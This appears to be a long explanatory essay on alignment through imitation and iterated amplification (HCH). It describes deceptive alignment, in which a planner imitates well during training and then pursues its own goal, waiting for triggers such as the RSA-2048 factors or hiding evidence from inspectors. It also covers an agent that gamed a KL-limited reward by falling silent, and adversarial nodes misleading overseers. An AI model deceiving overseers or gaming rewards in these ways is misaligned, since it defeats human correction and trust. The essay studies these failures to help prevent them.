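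Suppose a model behaves exactly like Paul Christiano, except that it is five IQ points less clever. Yudkowsky thinks a guarantee of this would be pretty good. A slightly duller Christiano might write a clumsy program, but he wouldn't hide a transmitter in it. This reasoning works only if the loss of cleverness is the only difference and people know that for sure.

An imitation that a human judge can't tell from a human may still cause harms that the judge can't detect. Yudkowsky says that such harms cover "an enormous amount of lethal territory", and that they are also why people can't make an untrusted superintelligence safe by inspecting its output. Being indistinguishable to a human judge is a much weaker condition than having a small total variation distance from the human, which limits what any judge could detect, however capable.

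The safest of these imitations may be the furthest from the original. A duller Christiano would probably word nearly every answer differently, so his total variation distance from the real Christiano could be close to 1. He is safe because nothing selected his mistakes for their effects. The imitation with the hidden transmitter differs from the original by a few characters, but those characters were selected for their effects. None of the measures above can detect this difference, because they depend only on how often answers occur, not on why.

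### How many human answers it takes to catch a cheat

If a distance can't show that a predictor is faithful, a laboratory could try testing predictors against real humans. Christiano once described a scheme for this to Yudkowsky. The laboratory would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one simply predicts faithfully. It would then look for cases where they disagree, check those cases against what a human does, and discard the predictors that do badly.

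Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many human answers this would need. He imagined a tree whose members send one another a quadrillion messages, a billion of which are vulnerable, meaning that a bad message there could corrupt the result. An unfaithful predictor has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing each vulnerable message with one that suits its purposes. On average, about a thousand bad messages would get through in a single run.

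The unfaithful predictor has to take that millionth of its probability from the answers a human might really give. Each time a human answers as expected, its odds against a faithful predictor are multiplied by 999,999/1,000,000. After a million human answers, they have fallen by a factor of about e, or 2.7. Reaching odds of 1000:1 against the unfaithful predictor takes about seven million answers, since e⁷ is roughly 1,100. Each answer takes a day of human work, so ruling out one unfaithful predictor would take about 19,000 years of labour.

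The number is so large because each human answer provides, on average, evidence against the predictor equal to the forward KL, which here is a millionth of a nat. Such a small forward KL makes the predictor look excellent in training and also makes it slow to detect.

Yudkowsky doubled his estimate to about fourteen million answers for a test of a million predictors. Some of them could place skewed bets on the human's answers, and about a thousand would be lucky enough to gain a 1000:1 advantage over the rest, so the test would have to reach a million to one. He thought, but wasn't sure, that it might take this many answers for each bad predictor.

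Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but not a very scary one compared with the others they faced, and he didn't give a method. Choosing the test questions well would certainly help against a predictor that cheats only on particular questions, but the one in Yudkowsky's example spreads its cheating thinly over all the vulnerable messages.

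It's also unclear how the test could work with imperfect predictors, which Yudkowsky considered an even larger issue. Suppose a faithful but mediocre predictor of Christiano loses 0.01 nats per answer because it is bad at guessing how people phrase things. It falls 1000:1 behind a perfect predictor after about 700 answers. The cheating predictor, which is excellent at phrasing, takes seven million answers to fall that far behind. A test of accuracy would therefore reject the faithful predictor and keep the dangerous one.

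Christiano thought this could probably be solved too, but by then he had another reason to be pessimistic about large collections of predictors, which was that a million probably wasn't enough. He agreed that running a million predictors to get one answer would be hopeless, and said that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Alternatively, a single imitator could consult the human whenever it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a limit on how likely such an imitator can make an event that would be unlikely with the human in charge.

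### When the teacher outgrows the student

Christiano has said that he used the block-stacking robot mainly to illustrate a problem with imitating an amplified agent, which buying a faster arm would not solve. With two subquestions per question, the model from round ten has to do the work of 1,023 Hughs, and the one from round twenty the work of over a million. The student has a limited number of parameters, so at some round no setting of them will reproduce the teacher, a problem called the capacity gap. A larger model postpones it, but each further round roughly doubles what the model has to fit.

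A student that lacks the capacity to match its teacher exactly will make some errors, and the measure of closeness influences which ones. Ke and colleagues describe a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. The student can represent only one direction, with a fixed amount of scatter around it. Under forward KL, it must cover both of the driver's choices, so it aims between them and often hits the tree. Under reverse KL, it steers to one side, because the driver never goes through the middle.

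Language models show the same tendencies. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), a student with limited capacity can spread its probability too widely under forward KL, while reverse KL encourages it to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely answers and ignore the others. Reverse KL has become popular in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given them. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, attribute its appeal to the capacity gap, because the student can concentrate on the teacher's behaviours that it is able to represent. The preference for a single answer isn't reliable, though. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that it fades as the teacher spreads its probability over more answers,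 although the paper's experiments with large language models showed no such reversal on average.

Reverse KL is clearly safer for the driver, but whether it is safer for a deliberation tree depends on which of the teacher's behaviours the student can represent. The robot that always fails is also concentrating on a behaviour it can represent. Suppose that a tree answers a hard question with a sound argument 95 per cent of the time and with a persuasive mistake the other 5 per cent, and that the student can reproduce only the mistake. Reverse KL then favours a student that makes the mistake every time, with a divergence of about three nats. It discourages behaviour the teacher never shows, but it can make the student habitually do something the teacher does only rarely. If the rare behaviour is to say "I don't know", the result is useless but harmless, and reverse KL does not distinguish this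 case from the harmful one.

Christiano's partial answer is to change the teacher's behaviour. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes a game with three players. Hugh, the teacher, performs the task, an AI called Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and another AI called Eva tries to tell them apart. Hugh must always succeed at the task, but he otherwise tries to behave like Arthur. In the blocks example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, and Arthur could then copy a successful attempt.

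Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* shows what goes wrong if Hugh doesn't adapt. In a video game, Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then spends its training trying to collect stars and ends up with very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in another way. If Hugh does adapt, he stops collecting stars once he sees the rule, and Eva has to find a different one.

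This helps safety because nobody in the game optimises for an effect on the outside world except Hugh, when he decides how to do the task. But Arthur can learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which may be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Christiano would build back up from the intersection with further rounds of training, but he was less certain how often this would work than he was for approval-based methods. Hugh also has to understand Eva's rule well enough to get around it. This is easy for stars, but for a tree of a thousand people writing an answer together, he might need a lot of help from other AI systems, which would already have to be safe.

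### Rating answers instead of copying them

Christiano's other response was to train the model to maximise a rating instead of imitating. He called this sensible, and the only response anyone really understood at the time. Under approval-based amplification, the human rates the robot highly for stacking blocks successfully but slowly, so it learns to stack them slowly. A limited student can look for the highest-rated answer it is able to give, even if the teacher would have given a different one.

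Hubinger objects that a model can earn the same reward by misleading the rater as by giving an answer that deserves approval. A false claim can also be easier to argue for than a true one. People will notice that something is wrong if a bad idea soon proves useless, but if its flaws take years to show, approval-based training may look better than it is until then. The problem also carries over to later models, because the human rates each new model with help from the previous one, which was itself trained to win approval.

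One compromise is to have the human answer first and then rate the model's answer by how close it is to their own. In theory, this makes HCH the limit of training again. Hubinger is sceptical, because the human still has to read the model's answer, which may change what the human thinks.

Another approach is to train an imitator first, then search for outputs that win approval while staying close to the imitator, as measured by KL. Christiano has mentioned this as a possible safeguard. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a small scale, using the language model Mixtral, which was trained to predict human text, as the imitator. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent's KL from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in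 others.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tends to be silent when the teacher is, and the reward model scored each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half marks. Starting the silence used up much of the allowance, but continuing it used almost none, because once a pattern has begun, Mixtral predicts that it will continue. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to this agent 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time.

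A limit of 10 nats roughly allows the agent to do routinely what the imitator would do once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who needs help. If they are right, the agent stayed within the limit relative to the imitator but exceeded it relative to the people being imitated. The task was trivial, the harm was slight, and no tree of humans was involved. But the weakness comes from the gap between the imitator and its source, so it would also affect a search kept close to any imperfect imitation of HCH.

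Christiano doubts that doing without approval-based training would avoid the problem. He argues that a competitive system will need to search many possible actions for the best-rated one anyway, and that a tree of humans amplifies whatever searching its members do, so any weakness in the raters has to be fixed either way. Another researcher replied that a search by the overseer is likely to be safer than one by the training process, because the overseer knows the question and can decide how many candidates to test and how to generate them.

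A 2026 essay by a sceptic of iterated amplification, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends the idea of approval separately from the rest of the scheme. An AI that seeks a human's future approval has a reason to manipulate the human. If the human's present judgment is instead used to score each plan before the AI acts, a plan to brainwash the human gets a low score. But an AI might consider billions of plans, too many for a human to read, so a learned substitute has to judge them. The substitute's judgments may differ from the human's, and the essay raises this problem but offers no solution. The substitute is itself an imitation of a human, and because the AI searches for plans that the substitute rates highly, the substitute's rare errors matter more than its average accuracy.

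### Less competent without being harmful

Christiano hopes to train imperfect imitations that "mess up all over the place" but definitely don't search for harmful outcomes, so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". These imitations could be much less capable than Yudkowsky's duller Christiano. On this view, the student can be far from HCH by every measure above, as long as its failures come from incompetence.

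A commenter on the exchange recalled a thought experiment that he and Christiano had discussed, in which humans do their best to assist aliens they cannot imitate at all well. Christiano thought the aliens could still train the humans to be useful without causing a catastrophe. The commenter at first worried that the humans would need to know endless details of alien life. He later came to agree with Christiano, because there don't seem to be many ways to cause a catastrophe and most are easy to recognise in advance. However, these humans want to help. The thought experiment makes it plausible that a well-meaning student can be safe without imitating accurately, but it does not show how training would produce a well-meaning student.

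Christiano responds that training needs to do more than compare answers. It needs informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer understands the student's thinking well enough to tell when it has chosen an action for its harmful side effect. The overseer might get this understanding from a second model that shares the student's parameters and explains what the student is doing. Training also needs reliability, which means finding the situations in which the student is most likely to behave badly, or else proving, or understanding from its internals, that it won't. He considers both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

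Both also need an overseer smarter than the student. In this scheme the overseer is a human consulting copies of the previous model, so oversight in each round depends on every earlier round having gone well and on the previous model being good enough to help. A student can be harmless while making many mistakes, but it must make few enough that copies of it can help oversee the next student.

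## What the imitating model may be computing inside

A student's mistakes may be harmless or dangerous depending on how it arrives at its answers, which training doesn't check. Many procedures could give the same answers on a finite set of questions, so an inner misaligned student can match its teacher on all of them. Its answers would go wrong only on questions unlike those in training, and a model meant to replace a huge tree of humans will face many such questions.

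*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the worrying case, in which the model's search for good actions still works in new situations but the objective that guides the search no longer matches what people want. This is the opposite of Yudkowsky's duller Christiano, who keeps his aims but loses some of his skill.

### Learning to plan

In a short 2019 text, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger gave a reason to expect such models from imitation in particular. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to a planning process when it learns to imitate them. It probably won't learn exactly the right process. The result might be an AI that plans competently for the wrong ends, and it would probably seek resources and influence to achieve them.

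Krueger's example is a human who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who cares only up to a point about how well things go. The model might infer the planning and miss the limit. Cohen and Hutter later explained that this might happen because "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". If Hugh spends an afternoon on a bus timetable, a planner without his limits might produce much the same timetable, so training on this example would do little to teach the model those limits. The limits would matter more if somebody asked the model to make sure the buses run on time for the next century.

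Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and gave three reasons why it might not. The human may have relied on information that the model lacks, in which case the model's solution could look very different from planning. The imitation may be close enough that its mistakes do little harm. Designers could also exclude planners by restricting the kinds of model that training considers. That restriction suits HCH poorly, because a model that can't plan could hardly reproduce a tree of humans working out a long plan. Krueger's argument requires only that the imitated decisions come from planning over a long horizon, not that a single human makes them, and HCH should plan further ahead than any one person.

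### Imitating well for strategic reasons

Krueger's planner goes wrong because the training data fit more than one planner, so more varied data should help. Hubinger and four co-authors described a harder case, usually called deceptive alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) restate the argument as it applies to imitation learners, then criticise it.

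Suppose training happens to produce a model containing a planner with some unrelated goal. Suppose the planner also correctly believes that it is part of a program running on a computer, that training will change the program's parameters if its answers differ from the human's, and that its answers will affect the world after training. The planner then best serves its goal by giving the human's answers for now. Its loss is as low as an honest imitator's, so training puts little pressure on it to change, and it can pursue its goal once people rely on it. Adding training questions doesn't help, because the planner answers those correctly too.

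This shows only that such a model could exist. As Cohen and Hutter point out, the 2019 paper never argued that training was more likely to produce the strategic model than the honest one, and its examples involved models that learn from rewards.

### Why imitation might be safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter think that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Since training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from humans, Cohen and Hutter want careful support for every step of any argument that the model would cause a catastrophe.

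They accept that a good imitator must be able to plan, because humans plan. But a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions, and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If the imitator uses the routine to work out which emails a human would send to get computers manufactured, the result is a list of unsent emails in the computer's memory. A dangerous plan would need something inside the model to carry it out, and the need to imitate human planning doesn't explain why that would be there.

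Cohen and Hutter reject Krueger's argument in three steps:

1. Training judges a model on all of its data. A model that imitates human planning in most situations but plans without limits in a few special ones is a clumsy explanation of the whole dataset, even if unlimited planning fits those few perfectly.
2. Designers couldn't avoid this by accident, with a dataset made up entirely of perfectly planned actions, because humans can't generally recognise which actions those are.
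3. Unlimited planning doesn't fit even the few. If the best way to achieve a goal is to take over the world first, just to be sure, no human has ever planned optimally. Someone who agonises over the wording of a paper for hours is being thorough, but hasn't taken over the world to protect the paper.

They add that if a small change would turn the wrong explanation into a better one, a capable training algorithm will probably make that change. This reply is persuasive for a finished model trained on plenty of data, but less so for one partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits on human planning. Such a model could do some damage as Hugh's helper in the next round.

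Cohen and Hutter's rebuttal of strategic imitation has two parts, the first of which concerns the planner's beliefs. A planner inside the network exists only because it helps the network predict humans. It needs to know about the world to do that, but it doesn't need to believe that its choices affect anything beyond the current calculation, or that anything continues after the next change to the parameters. It has never observed the network affecting the outside world. It also doesn't need an idea of what it is, and current planning algorithms work well without one. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a planner with all three of the required beliefs is more complicated than the argument assumes, and so less likely to emerge.

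The second part grants the planner its beliefs and asks whether it could protect itself:

1. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. Cohen and Hutter call this the subimitator.
2. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's answer. A rock could do that.
3. The planner has only one viable choice, which is to approve, so it has no way to steer how training changes its parameters.
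4. Training will therefore tend to wear the planner away and reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions.
5. If the planner and the subimitator share parameters, the same pressure applies. A network trained to recognise both pictures and music will get worse at music if all further training uses pictures.

Cohen and Hutter say this is not a "knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture, and nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like.

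The claim about beliefs looks weaker in the training loop for HCH than in ordinary imitation. Hugh consults the model, so its outputs affect what it later has to predict, and the training data contain evidence of this. Hubinger mentions that a model could exploit this effect by giving simpler and less useful answers, which could make the human who consults it easier to predict. A planner that did this would already be choosing answers for their effects beyond the current calculation.

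The claim about wear is stronger here, at least once there is a capacity gap, because the student has no parameters to spare for a planner that only ever outputs approval. But a planner that also helps imitate HCH would be worth keeping. Training would then have to remove the planner's goal while leaving its skill, and experiments would be needed to find out how reliably it does so.

### When the demonstrator is HCH

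Cohen and Hutter's opening observation is about individual humans, and it may show only that no human has ever been able to take over the world, not that none would want to. The difference hardly matters for a model with roughly one person's abilities, but it matters a great deal for an imitation of HCH. HCH is meant to do what no person can, and there is no record of it declining to take control.

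The second half of the observation is easier to defend. Few people would accept human extinction, and a tree of such people seems unlikely to choose it knowingly. But this assumes that the tree as a whole shares its members' values, which Yudkowsky disputes. Christiano himself wrote in 2021, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that "HCH is probably not aligned".

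Some of Cohen and Hutter's other replies also rely on the limits of human ability. They consider an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. They think this is safe because the human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the plan in the story wouldn't work, but HCH might know how. Similarly, a human's plans are easy to tell from those of an unlimited planner, but the difference should shrink as the HCH tree gets better at planning. Cohen and Hutter contrast systems trained to be as human-like as possible with systems trained to be as competent as possible. A model trained to imitate HCH belongs partly in both groups.

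Their argument applies more directly to a single node. Each training example shows one person spending a limited time on one question with some helpers, and a bid for world domination would stand out there as much as they say. This gives some reason to trust the model's answers to small, ordinary questions, but much less reason to trust the result of combining a billion such answers.

### An imitator that asks for help

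A designer could try to limit what dangerous planners can do instead of arguing that they are unlikely. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues do this with an imitator that considers many hypotheses about how the human behaves and hands control back to the human when the plausible hypotheses disagree.

The imitator gives each hypothesis a weight and updates the weights whenever it observes the human act. It then ranks the hypotheses by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any selected hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator has the human act instead.

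Suppose two hypotheses remain. One predicts that Hugh will choose the first transit design with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.3, while the other predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator chooses the first design with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.3, and asks Hugh the remaining tenth of the time. If one of the hypotheses is true, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than Hugh is to take it. A false hypothesis that predicts a terrible action can therefore make the imitator ask for help, but can't make it take that action.

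Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem. A travel agent picks restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, hypotheses about the agent. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients need a restaurant in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4 per cent of the steps that required a decision.

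The paper also proves that this behaviour is general. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The chance of asking for help shrinks over time, enough that the sum of its cubes over all future steps is finite. While the true hypothesis stays on the list, there is also an upper limit on how likely the imitator can make any event, and this limit falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely with the human acting throughout.

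The theorem's limit falls extremely slowly. If the half-million hypotheses in the restaurant example start with equal weight, the limit drops below 100 per cent only for events whose probability under the human is less than about e to the power of minus 6 × 10¹⁹. The theorem guarantees nothing for likelier events, although the imitator did well in practice. Cohen and colleagues say that better rates may be possible. The theorem is best read as a proof that this kind of safety is possible even when mistakes can't be undone.

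It also rests on several assumptions. The true description of the human must be among the hypotheses. The designers must set α well below that description's starting weight, which they don't know. An action must have the same effect whether the human or the imitator takes it. And the human must remain available, because the imitator never entirely stops asking.

The first of these assumptions is especially doubtful for HCH. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented the result to other alignment researchers, justified the assumption by noting that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. But in amplification, the demonstrator is a human with many copies of the model, and so is bigger than the imitator. The guarantee would also keep the imitator close to Hugh's behaviour with his current helpers, even if they mislead him.

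### What the questions would cost

In the discussion of the result, Christiano described a case in which the imitator has to ask for help too often to be practical. There are N equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true, and N decisions. In all but one of the decisions, every hypothesis predicts the right action except a single false one. In the remaining decision, every hypothesis except the true one predicts a catastrophic action. Nothing distinguishes that decision from the others in advance, so the imitator has to ask all N times. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought that w for a real human was probably below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

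Cohen thought this case was a "pretty preposterous" picture of the real world. He expected most false hypotheses to make mistakes early, so that each question would eliminate a large share of them. He expected the trouble to start only when the remaining false hypotheses were treacherous, meaning that they predict the human correctly until a false prediction would serve their own ends.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions to the human, for humans who always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the treacherous hypotheses have a total starting weight of at most ε, and that the true one has at least δ. The imitator adds up the weight behind each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, the treacherous hypotheses can't have decided the result, so the imitator gives that answer.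 Otherwise, it refers the question to the human, unless all the remaining hypotheses agree. The number of questions referred to the human is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 1 per cent and δ is 0.001 per cent, this comes to about a thousand.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for such humans, and they went on to argue about the size of ε/δ. He thought there was a significant chance that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. If describing a human takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't surprise him for the honest description to be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the honest description to be shorter, because a treacherous hypothesis has to compute the truth and then compute when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.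 Neither could calculate the ratio, so the resources the method would need could fall anywhere in an enormous range.

A deliberation tree also needs greater accuracy. Suppose the imitator may make a catastrophe at most 1 + η times as likely as the human would. Christiano thought the number of questions put to the human must grow at least as fast as 1/η, and that HCH might require an η as small as one divided by the number of nodes. For the tree of 1.1 billion nodes, that could mean asking a human on the order of a billion questions, unless the predictors could also learn from what the human would have said elsewhere in the tree.

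Hubinger objected that laboratories don't train models this way. Ordinary training adjusts a single network step by step, and he thought most of the danger lay in how this differs from weighing hypotheses. A single network has no list of rival hypotheses whose disagreement could trigger a question.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for a learner that asks a mentor when its situation is unlike those it has seen before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks falls to zero, even though some mistakes are permanent. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only worlds with a finite number of states, where a learner could eventually ask about every state.

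The drawback, as with the Wasserstein distance, is that somebody must choose the measure, and here nearby situations must actually call for similar actions. Progress also becomes very slow when situations can differ in many ways. With n dimensions of difference, the bound on the total shortfall in reward over T steps grows roughly as T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Questions written in ordinary language differ in far more than 100 ways, and even for n = 100 the bound on the average shortfall falls by only about 13 per cent between the first step and the trillionth.

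### Holding a planner close to an imitator

In the 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, limiting a reward-seeking agent's KL divergence from the imitator Mixtral didn't stop the agent from falling silent. They attribute this to the possibilities that a good imitator can't rule out.

One hypothesis about Hugh is that he behaves as usual until a particular event first happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the plain hypothesis that he always behaves as usual, so past data can't count against it. An open-minded imitator gives it less weight only because it is more complicated. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the switching hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the plain one's weight. A reward-seeking agent can then wait for the event and make the switch for a penalty of at most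 about 14 nats, even if the real Hugh would never do so. Realistic descriptions would be longer, but the agent incurs the penalty only once, however long it then acts.

More training data helps very little. It will include some simple events that had never happened before, but others always remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. The Mixtral experiment supports only part of the explanation, because silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earned. Longer conversations with the same total allowance didn't restore the teacher's normal behaviour. Agents with the smaller allowance were silent about as often as before, and those with the larger one were silent more often.

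Cohen and colleagues' paper, published in its final form in 2025, proposes keeping the agent close to the imitator that asks for help. As long as the imitator's list of candidate models still includes the true model of the human, it never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. The agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. Nobody knew how to build a practical version for language models. Using several models and checking where they disagree might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing.

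### Overseers that look inside the model

Hubinger proposes two safeguards designed for ordinary neural networks. In both, the overseer is Amp(M), a human who consults the current model M. The overseer uses transparency tools, methods for inspecting a network's internals to work out what it is computing.

With intermittent oversight, M is trained by plain imitation, and the overseer inspects it each time the model serving as Hugh's helper changes. The overseer looks for signs of deception and tries to provoke catastrophic behaviour. If it finds either, the designers can fix the problem or start again. This assumes that inspections are frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, because a model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. It also assumes that the overseer is better at finding deception than M is at hiding it. The overseer is at least as strong as the models that M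 has learned to imitate, but M may have become stronger than those models by finding a more efficient way to do the same work.

Hubinger proposes to make the inspection easier by checking whether the model is myopic, a simpler property than honesty. He calls a model myopic if it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without regard to the answer's consequences. Such a model would not give good answers now as a way to gain influence later, so an overseer who could confirm that a model is myopic would not need to recognise every form of deception. Confirming this is difficult because a strategic model would give the same answers, so the overseer would have to examine the network's internals.

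The other safeguard is relaxed adversarial training. At every stage, the loss rewards M for imitating well and penalises it according to the overseer's estimate of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. This could steer M away from deception before it starts. But it also rewards M for looking safe to the overseer, so M may end up with internals that pass inspection without being safe.

The estimate can't come only from running the model on test questions. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that fails at random, at a fixed but unknown rate. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand and the model answers a million training questions acceptably, there is still about a 50 per cent chance that it fails at least once in the next million. A deceptive model could do much worse by waiting for a sign that training is over. Christiano's example of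 such a sign is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that was published as a challenge and that nobody has factored. Testers can't put the factors in a question, but somebody may publish them after the model is in use, and anyone can then check that they are correct.

The "relaxed" version gets around this by letting the adversary, the part of the system that looks for failures, describe a kind of situation instead of producing the actual question. The description might be "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. To do this without running the model on an example, the overseer must understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour.

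Since the overseer consults M, a deceptive M could also corrupt the overseer's judgment. Hubinger suggests using an older version of M that people trust, finding when the unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and retraining from just before then. This works only if M can't learn to fool the overseer between inspections.

The hardest requirement is that there be a capable model the overseer can confidently approve. The overseer can reject a model over any plausible doubt, and can always find one if the network is opaque. Approving a model requires enough insight into it to rule out bad behaviour in situations that nobody can create in advance, including those in which more information or more time to think would make an honest model deceptive. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* concludes that the approach has little chance of working unless capable models can be made this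 transparent without becoming much weaker or much harder to find.

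## How errors add up within one tree

A deliberation tree uses the student's answers to hundreds or even billions of questions to produce one final answer, so even a tiny failure rate per node can ruin most of the tree's final answers. This can happen even if an overseer has inspected the student closely enough to trust it on nearly every question.

As an illustration, take a tree in which each node asks three subquestions and there are five levels below the root. It has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes. Suppose that nodes fail independently, each with probability p, and that one bad node is enough to spoil the final answer. The tree then fails with probability

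1 − (1 − p)³⁶⁴

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent per node spoils about 31 per cent of answers, and a rate of 1 per cent spoils about 97 per cent. In the earlier tree of 1.1 billion nodes, even a rate of one in a billion would spoil about two-thirds of answers.

The assumption that one bad node makes the whole tree fail is too pessimistic for honest mistakes. Hugh will notice, for example, if a helper prices a tram line at forty dollars. If each bad subanswer has only a one-in-five chance of misleading the node that reads it, and each node has a failure rate of 1 per cent, the 364-node tree fails about 2.3 per cent of the time. Adding more levels never takes this above about 2.4 per cent. If the chance of being misled is one in two, the tree fails about 18 per cent of the time and gets worse with every level. The threshold between these two patterns is a one-in-three chance, because each node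 reads three subanswers.

The pessimistic assumption is more reasonable for malign failures, since a bad answer chosen for its effects will also be chosen so that its reader accepts it. Christiano's analysis therefore treats a failing node as an adversary.

Even an unintended error can mislead every node that relies on it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes language models working out sales tax in five subtasks. If the first model misclassifies the sale, the error can bias later reasoning about jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a tree has one advantage over a single long train of thought. A subtask returns only its answer and discards its working, so a slip in the working can't confuse other nodes unless it changes the answer. But this also means the node above can't check the working.

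### Voting among copies

In 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent so that the whole fails less often than one copy. The simplest version takes a majority vote among three copies. If each copy fails independently with probability p, at least two of them fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. A failure rate per node of 1 per cent then falls to about 0.03 per cent, and the 364-node tree's failure rate falls from 97 per cent to about 10 per cent.

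Votes are harder to count when answers are written in prose than when they are numbers, because three good answers to a question about transit policy will all be worded differently. Christiano therefore has the copies talk for a while, propose an answer each, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. This goes well if all three copies are aligned and probably goes badly if two are adversarial, which is rare. Most of the risk comes from cases with one adversarial copy, which arise about 3 per cent of the time when each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being adversarial.

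If the two good copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate is back to 1 per cent, the same as without voting. If they let the bad proposal through only one time in ten, the node fails about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the tree still fails about 69 per cent of the time. Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure could turn a modest advantage into a large one.

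He also said the copies must have similar abilities, because a malicious superintelligence would probably get its way in a discussion with two well-meaning humans. They need some way to agree on one good answer when there are many. If a task takes several steps, they also need a shared plan. Otherwise, choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only that copy understands. Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think about the question.

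Voting works very well on tasks that avoid these difficulties. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins it. In earlier tests, models working alone went wrong within a few hundred moves.

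Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept sampling answers until one led every other by three votes, and it made no errors in the entire run.

Suppose a single sample is right with probability p, which is above one half, and there is only one rival answer. If the winner must lead by k votes, the probability of a wrong decision is

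1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

When p is 99 per cent, each additional vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the tree of 1.1 billion nodes, a lead of six votes would give about a 99.9 per cent chance that no node makes an error, and would take little more than six samples per node.

The puzzle is the best case for voting, because each move had one correct answer, so the system could count identical answers, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. A node in HCH also has to decide how to split up its question. The same researchers have started experiments in which models vote on the split as well, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

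### Copies that make the same mistake

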